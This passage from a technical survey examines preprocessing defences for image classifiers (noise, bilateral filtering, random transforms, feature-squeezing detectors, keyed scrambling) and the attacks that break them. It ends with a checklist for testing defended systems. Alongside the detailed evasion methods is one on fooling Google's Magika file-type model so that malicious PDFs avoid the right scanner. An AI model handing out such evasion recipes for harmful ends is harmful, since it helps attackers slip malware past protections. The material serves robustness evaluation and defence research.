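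The bound for noise models the length of the noise vector as the absolute value of a single normally distributed number. In 3,072 dimensions, however, the standard deviation of the length is only about 1.3% of its typical value. If the error ball's radius is 1.1 times the typical length, the noise almost always stays inside the ball, but the formula gives an upper limit of 73% for the probability that it does. If the radius is half the typical length, the formula gives 38%, although the true probability is practically zero.

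Another problem with the argument is that the noise is much larger than the perturbation budget. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18 per value, or 46 levels. Its typical L2 length is therefore 9.9, while the L2 budget is 0.51. Nearly every noisy image lands far outside the region whose volume the theory holds fixed, so the answer depends on errors outside that region.

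Noise works against thin error regions, and filters work against distant ones. But an error region can be both broad and close while filling almost none of the budget ball, as happens beyond a flat boundary in high dimensions. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through images and their nearby errors, and the boundaries looked roughly flat. A region with a flat boundary can withstand both noise and filtering, so it doesn't follow from the theory that the two defences complement each other.

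### Do noise and filtering reinforce each other?

Stalder and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show a large gain from combining more steps with more random draws per step. The first attack in the table took 10 steps with one draw each, while the EOT attack took 50 steps with two draws each.

| Preprocessing | Clean | L∞ attack | L∞ attack with EOT | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
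| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

Under the first L∞ attack, the filter alone added 0.8 points, the noise alone added 25.3, and the two together added 36.3. The combined gain exceeded the sum of the separate gains under four of the five attacks, all except the L2 attack.

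This can happen without two complementary mechanisms. Suppose the nearest error to an unprotected image is at a tenth of the budget, and a filter doubles this distance. The attack still needs only a fifth of the budget, so accuracy stays at zero. If noise has already moved many errors close to the limit of the budget, the same doubling moves them past it and saves those images. The filter doubles the distance in both cases, but accuracy at a single budget shows the effect only in the second. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation under each condition would show it in both.

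The stronger attack also cut the combined system's accuracy by about half, from 36.5% to 18.9%. The attack used more steps as well as more draws, so the drop isn't due to averaging alone. The best version of the system, with 50 rounds of filtering at test time, fell from 47.3% to 30.8%. A network adversarially trained with little compute fell only from 48.1% to 40.3%.

Stalder and colleagues then added noise and filtering to larger, adversarially trained networks. They tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and with a version of it that uses EOT.

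| Network | Without preprocessing, AutoAttack | With preprocessing, AutoAttack | With preprocessing, AutoAttack and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The new system's headline result is 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the best earlier model. With EOT, it scores 73.00% and no longer leads, although it took far less computation to train.

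On Imagenet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the gain from combining noise with the filter disappeared. At a perturbation budget of about 4/255, accuracy under attack was 10.9% without preprocessing, 27.0% with the filter, 38.2% with noise, and 37.9% with noise followed by the filter. Clean accuracy was about 87%, which left plenty of room for improvement, although Stalder and colleagues suggest that each defence already works too well to leave much. These results fit the explanation based on distance better. At this smaller budget, some images are still classified correctly without any defence, so the filter's effect is visible.

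Stalder and colleagues themselves suspect some gradient masking. Their larger networks gained most from preprocessing at budgets above those used in training, and under L2 attacks. The extra gain at large budgets didn't appear under TABPDA, an attack they designed to avoid masking, although preprocessing still helped somewhat.

TABPDA leaves out the noise and attacks the filtered image, on the grounds that zero-mean noise doesn't change the average output. That is true if the noise is added after the filter, but the main experiments add it before, and a bilateral filter is nonlinear. In the earlier two-pixel example, the filter reduces a difference of 2 levels to 0.02. If noise moves that difference up or down by 18 levels with equal probability, the filtered difference is 15.2 or −9.0, which average 3.1. TABPDA may therefore miss some of the remaining errors.

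### Too little randomness, or a classifier trained to ignore it

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, questioned whether breaking most random defences requires a special attack. They repeated attacks that had broken five such defences with EOT, but used only one random draw per step. After they adjusted the step size and number of steps, the attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, with no more gradient computations than before and sometimes 150 times fewer. An ordinary attack already averages over the randomness because each step uses a new draw.

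EOT became useful when the noise was strong. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on ImageNet, an attack with 100 steps and ten noise draws per step produced the chosen wrong label for 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. Both attacks used the same number of gradient computations.

Strong randomness also lowers accuracy on clean images, so defenders usually retrain the classifier on transformed ones. The classifier then learns to give the same answer whatever T does. If f(T(x)) = f(x) held for every input and every draw, T would have no effect on attacks either.

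Gao and colleagues illustrate this with single-number inputs. The two classes are centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the sign of the input. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1. The next table gives the values of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.5.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share kept |
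|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Boundary moved to match the noise | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The noise never increases the share of inputs classified correctly under attack (third column). It appears to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, until the classifier adapts to the noise. That column rises only because it excludes inputs that the noise itself causes the classifier to get wrong.

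Their experiments on Imagenette show a similar pattern. Random combinations of up to six transformations gave some protection to a classifier that had not been trained on them. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks at 8/255 then succeeded on nearly every image. Gaussian noise also lost much of its benefit after retraining, though not as much as the random transformations did.

The one-number example can't show any benefit from voting, because its boundary is a single point. With a curved boundary, a vote over noisy copies can remove thin error regions near the image, and randomised smoothing can certify the result. The noise doesn't have to be unpredictable to the attacker for this to work. Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing with fresh noise and smoothing that reused the same noise for every query had nearly the same robust accuracy under PGD once the vote included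 about five copies.

They also fixed the initial noise in DiffPure. Accuracy was 67% with one noise pattern and 83% with two, and with three it matched the original's 88%. The attack was probably weak, since Liu and Wei later measured only 23.7% accuracy for a purifier with fixed noise, so the DiffPure figures may understate how much it depends on randomness.

Stalder and colleagues added noise both when training their networks and when testing them, and training on noisy images can itself move errors farther away. Testing the same networks without noise would show how much of the increase from 0.2% to 25.5% depends on randomness at test time.

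### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, tried to add much more randomness. Their defence, BaRT, applies many randomly chosen transformations to each image, in random order and at varying strengths. They reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of previous work. Their supplementary material gives their explanation, which is that a single perturbation can't always satisfy so many possible combinations at once.

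In 2022, *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* tested a reconstruction of BaRT on Imagenette and found a flaw in the original attack, which approximated each transformation with a small neural network. Each output pixel of the network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network couldn't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much farther. The table gives accuracy at 16/255 with different sources of gradients.

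| Gradients used | All transformations | Only differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| Trained stand-ins | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients where available | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Even treating every transformation as the identity worked better than using the trained approximations. True gradients worked best, and they were available for 21 of the 26 transformations.

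The 2022 study then tuned the transformations to make the defence as strong as possible and kept only differentiable ones. Ordinary EOT left 70.79% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 89.04% without an attack. A better search left 6.34%. It made three changes:

- It averaged the model's raw class scores over the draws before computing the loss, and used the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one as the loss.
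- It gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, because these agree better from one draw to the next.
- It combined several running averages of past steps, so that a single unusual draw had less influence.

The first two changes reduce the variation between gradient estimates, and the third makes the search less sensitive to the remaining variation. The new attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off. Accuracy was still 23% with only the running averages, and 51% with only the other two changes.

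For about 93% of the images that the system classified correctly on average, a single perturbation defeated most random combinations. Ordinary EOT had missed most of the feasible set at a level near one half. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the two attacks was much smaller, with 33.83% accuracy under ordinary EOT and 29.91% under the new attack.

AutoAttack was an even weaker attack than ordinary EOT, leaving 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette with ten draws per gradient. Its attacks usually stop at the first wrong answer, which may be due to one unlucky draw, rather than search for a perturbation that succeeds most of the time. Its mode for random models, which uses 20 draws, left 88.62%. These results are a reason to treat Stalder and colleagues' AutoAttack figures, even those with EOT, as upper bounds on robust accuracy.

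Adversarial training raised the tuned defence's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 to 41.30%. But two ordinary adversarially trained networks without random transformations scored higher, at 45.30% and 46.89%.

### Attackers with few queries, and current tests

Randomness is more useful against an attacker who sees only the system's answers and can submit few queries, because it makes those answers noisy. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report no evidence that randomness helps against attackers with full access, apart from the certificates of randomised smoothing.

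Attackers can average out the noise by making more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested an attack that submits each candidate image up to ten times and averages the outputs. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images against one random-noise defence, using up to 10,000 queries per image.

Recent evaluations of random models still often use few draws per attack step. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a randomised model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD with five draws per step. Accuracy fell steadily from 79.80% after ten steps to 76.10% after 100, which is consistent with informative gradients. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass the usual checks for gradient masking and still depend on it. Repeating the PGD attack with 20 or more draws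 per step would be a more direct test, since that change lowered accuracy substantially in *DRIFT*.

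## How should the set's size and shape guide the design of a defence?

A classifier can tell a cat from a dog only if T gives different outputs for the two photographs. An attacker can use any difference that T keeps, so no useful transformation empties the feasible set at every budget. A designer can at most push the nearest error beyond the budget without causing too many errors on clean images. Some choices add few such errors, such as anti-aliased scaling, which removes an advantage that the scaler gave the attacker, but most remove information that the classifier was using.

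### Can T remove only the cues that people don't use?

Classifiers may rely on faint patterns that people ignore. If T removed only those patterns, the attacker could no longer use them, and people could still recognise the picture. Suppose a classifier measures a coarse cue a and a fine cue b and is correct when the score a + 4b is positive, and suppose T removes b.

| Image | Score before | L2 distance to an error before | Score after | Distance after |
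|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 0.5 | 5 | 1.21 | 3 | 3 |
| a = −0.5, b = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.36 | −0.5 | already wrong |

T makes the first image about two and a half times as hard to attack, but it causes an error on the second, where only the fine cue gave the right answer. The idea can therefore work if most images resemble the first and T can separate the two kinds of cue.

Zhang and Gao (2021), in *Countering Adversarial Examples*, tried to separate adversarial perturbations from ordinary image content with JPEG. They compared the strength of the two at each of the 64 frequencies, then used a quantization step of 16 where image content was relatively strong and 50 elsewhere. They also fine-tuned classifiers on compressed images with added noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, their method scored 63.01% on clean images and 30.85% under PGD with ten restarts, while the better of two adversarially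 trained networks scored 60.42% and 31.08%.

Clean accuracy improves slightly with about the same robustness, and training on noisy images may account for much of the improvement. As with Feature Distillation, an attacker who knows the steps can also concentrate on the frequencies with the smaller step.

A network can use the same cues as people and still react far too strongly to small changes in them. The defence "ensemble everything everywhere", which gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, illustrates this. When an attack with no limit on perturbation size turned a blank image into a "cat", the result had features that people recognise as cat-like, which suggested that the network relied on human cues. But Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its accuracy at 8/255 from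 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

### Training the classifier through T

Putting a codec or purifier in front of a finished robust classifier made it easier to attack in the earlier tests. Training with T in place at least lets the classifier adapt to the images it will receive. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, passed several transformed copies of each image through one network and averaged the outputs. For each training image, they used PGD to look for the perturbation that maximises the total loss over all the copies,

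max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ L(f(Tᵢ(x + δ)), y),

and then adjusted the network to reduce that loss. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with crops as the transformations and seven steps of PGD as the attack.

| Crops used in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 47.3% |
| 1 | 80.5% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 83.1% | 53.3% |
| 8 | 87.9% | 54.4% |

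A single fixed crop made the network worse on both counts. With eight crops, the network gained seven points under attack, or about five when compared with the 49.7% that another table in the paper gives for the network without crops. Each of the eight copies scored between 52.6% and 54.1% when attacked alone, so most of the gain came from training rather than averaging.

On MNIST, training on perturbations that had to work against all the crops at once gave 95.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 93.4% for perturbations fitted to one crop at a time and 93.2% for ordinary adversarial training. Yao and colleagues suggest that perturbations fitted to single crops push the network in contradictory directions.

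The attack in the table used few steps, and a 20-step attack lowered the eight-crop network's accuracy from 54.4% to 50.3%. A different network, trained without crops using another form of adversarial training called TRADES, reached 56.6% under a 20-step attack, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9%. A designer should therefore compare training through T with the best training available without it.

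### Comparing predictions before and after T

T can also help to detect an attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, run the classifier on the original image and on "squeezed" copies, which they make by rounding or smoothing. Their system rejects the image if

max over i of ‖g(x) − g(Tᵢ(x))‖₁ > t,

where g(x) lists the probabilities of the classes. The score on the left runs from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of two different classes. The threshold t is the value that about 5% of clean images exceed.

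A successful perturbation must now fool the classifier on the original image and keep the score at or below t. The feasible set is therefore part of the undefended set. Unlike rounding every input, this use of T can't create new wrong labels, but it rejects some clean images.

The extra condition can be loose. On CIFAR-10, the threshold t was 1.14. If the classifier is certain that the attacked image shows a dog but gives the squeezed copy a 55% chance of being a cat and a 45% chance of being a dog, the score is 1.10. This is below t, so the system accepts the image and answers "dog", although the classifier rates the squeezed copy as more likely a cat.

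Against attacks designed without knowledge of the detectors, the detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, and rejected 4%, 5% and 8% of clean images. The CIFAR-10 detector caught at least 98% of Carlini–Wagner images but only 21% of those from FGSM, a much cruder attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing is less effective at removing FGSM's larger perturbations.

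Sharma and Chen (2018) confirmed in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that larger perturbations can evade the detector. They did not tailor the Carlini–Wagner attack to the detector and only required it to make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 32% to 100%, while the average L2 length of the perturbations grew from 0.27 to 2.83, more than five times the common budget of 0.5.

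An attack designed with knowledge of the defence needs a much smaller perturbation. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, evaded a detector that combined 3-bit rounding with a median filter on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. Their perturbations had an average length of 0.60, compared with 0.21 for the bare classifier. Against the rounding alone, their attack needed 0.95. It is hard to see how 0.60 and 0.95 could both be true minima, since a perturbation that evades the combined detector normally has to fool the classifier on the rounded copy too. The attack probably missed shorter perturbations, because it had no gradient through the rounding and relied on random restarts.

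Xu and colleagues answered that the same method succeeded on only 68% of MNIST images against their newer detector, which had a much lower threshold. The success rate fell to 1% when they limited changes to 0.3 of the pixel range. But they got the 1% by clipping perturbations from an unlimited attack, and a search that respects the limit from the start could find successful perturbations that clipping missed.

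A theorem offers a quick check on such claims. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust at budget ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2:

1. Take an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts it, use the detector's label.
2. Otherwise, search within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean image is within that distance.
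3. Use the label of whatever the search finds. That image is within ε of the clean one, where a robust detector never accepts a wrong label.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it lets us work out what a detector's claimed robustness implies for classification. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would yield a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

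### Requiring a perturbation to defeat several transformations

If a system errs only when the classifier is wrong on every transformed copy, its feasible set is the intersection of the sets for the separate transformations. A majority vote is easier to defeat because the attacker doesn't have to fool the classifier on every copy.

How much an intersection helps depends on whether the transformations require different perturbations. Suppose each of k systems has a flat decision boundary at L2 distance d, and the shortest attacks on any two of them point in directions with cosine c. The shortest perturbation that crosses all k boundaries has length

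d · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

| Number of transformations | Unrelated attacks (c = 0) | Similar attacks (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41d | 1.15d |
| 9 | 3.00d | 1.34d |
| 72 | 8.49d | 1.40d |

With c = 0.5, even an unlimited number of transformations can't raise the length above 1.41d. A designer therefore gains more by choosing transformations that need different attacks than by using more transformations.

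*ATHENA* (2020) trains a separate classifier for each transformation and combines their answers, on the view that many diverse, weak defences can complement one another. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from*, studied such a design with 72 transformations. Among the classifiers for reversible transformations, such as shifts, flips and rotations, a PGD perturbation made against one classifier also fooled another 60% of the time on average. Attacking just one of these classifiers lowered the whole group's accuracy to 33%.

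Groups that used irreversible transformations, such as blurring and compression, kept about 50% accuracy, and adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues conclude that irreversibility provides the protection. But they attacked these groups only with perturbations transferred from other models, because they saw no practical way to carry a perturbation back through an irreversible step. BPDA provides one, so the extra protection may be partly due to the weaker attack.

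Combining detectors produced a similarly small gain. When He and colleagues combined three independent detectors, the average perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.11 to 0.18.

### Keeping T secret

Secrecy can make members of the feasible set harder to find, though it doesn't change the set. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Gmail uses Magika to send attachments to the right malware scanner, so an attacker who disguises a PDF as another type may avoid the PDF scanner.

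Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Gmail used the same model that Google had published, so anyone could compute its gradients. Changing 13 bytes was enough to mislead the model in 90% of cases without breaking the file. The researchers also removed the file extension from a malicious PDF and, with Gmail's permission, sent it between their own accounts.

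The next tests used private versions of the model, so the attacker had to train substitute models, find changes that fooled them and try the same changes on the private model.

| What the defender keeps secret | What the attacker has | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The deployed model | 90% with 13 bytes changed |
| The result of retraining with a new random seed | One substitute | 35% with 10 bytes changed |
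| Which bytes the model reads | Up to 4,096 substitutes | Over 90% |
| The key for one round of AES | 512 substitutes | About 20% with 50 bytes changed |

Changing the byte offsets failed because the number of plausible offsets is limited. The attacker can train substitute models for many of them, and can save computation by sending test files to narrow down which offsets are in use.

The last row uses part of AES, a standard cipher that scrambles data in 16-byte blocks with a secret key. Nasr and colleagues apply one round of scrambling to the file's bytes and train the classifier on the result. AES has at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so an attacker can't train a substitute classifier for each. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. More rounds lowered accuracy considerably, because changing a single bit of the file then changes too much of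 the classifier's input.

Anyone with the key can undo the scrambling, so this T removes no directions. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the system, or one who can make a very large number of queries, could still succeed. Changing many bytes at random also causes some errors. The 50-byte limit is not a natural one, since malware can contain thousands of altered bytes and still work.

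The defence may not carry over to photographs. File types differ so strongly that a classifier can recognise them even after the cipher scrambles the files. In a photograph, sensor noise slightly alters most pixel values, and the cipher would turn those small changes into large ones in nearly every block.

### Matching the measure to the threat

The set's volume is a suitable measure for random faults, while the length of the smallest feasible perturbation matters more for an attacker who knows T and can search. The survival rate is suitable for attackers who reuse existing perturbations without knowing about T, and it applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Magika's private versions face an attacker with partial knowledge, so they need a fourth measure, the success of perturbations made on the best substitutes the attacker could build.

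A defence can do well on one measure and fail on another. Region-based classification labels 10,000 random images from a small box around the input and returns the most common label, so the result depends on how much of the box's volume is misclassified. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) report in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* that it kept 79% accuracy on ImageNet against Carlini–Wagner perturbations made without accounting for it, and 34.7% against FGSM. Attacks that accounted for the defence defeated it.

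### How to test a defended system

1. Attack the whole system, including T and any vote or rejection step, because that is what a capable attacker faces.
2. Try exact gradients and stand-ins, and test every perturbation on the real system. Either kind of gradient can miss errors that the other finds.
3. Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. A learned codec lost nearly half its apparent robustness between 10 and 400 steps. If T is random, increase the number of draws as well.
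4. Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, the search is probably faulty.
5. Report errors on clean inputs with and without T, and any clean inputs that the system rejects, to separate the harm done by T from the harm done by the attack.

The tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much the second and third steps can matter. The system they attacked merges predictions from several network layers using CrossMax, which rescales the scores and keeps the third-highest for each class. CrossMax gives poor gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average during the search and then tested the perturbations on the original system. Each of the last three rows adds to the attack above it.

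| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The test used only 100 images per dataset, but the drop in accuracy is far too large to be a sampling error. With one version of the attack, using more than about 100 random draws per step no longer lowered accuracy consistently.

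A tester can also plant errors that a working attack should find. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image had an error nearby, then ran the defence's original evaluation on the retrained network. The evaluation found an error for only 60% of the images, which showed it was too weak to support the published claim.

Attack code can have faults too. In the first version of their study, each stage of the attack measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were ten times the permitted size. They now save the attacked images and test them on the original defence with a separate program. For a system that rounds its inputs, the saved images should contain only whole-number pixel values, as a real file does. Otherwise, a perturbation may work only because of fractional values that are lost when the attacker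 saves the image.
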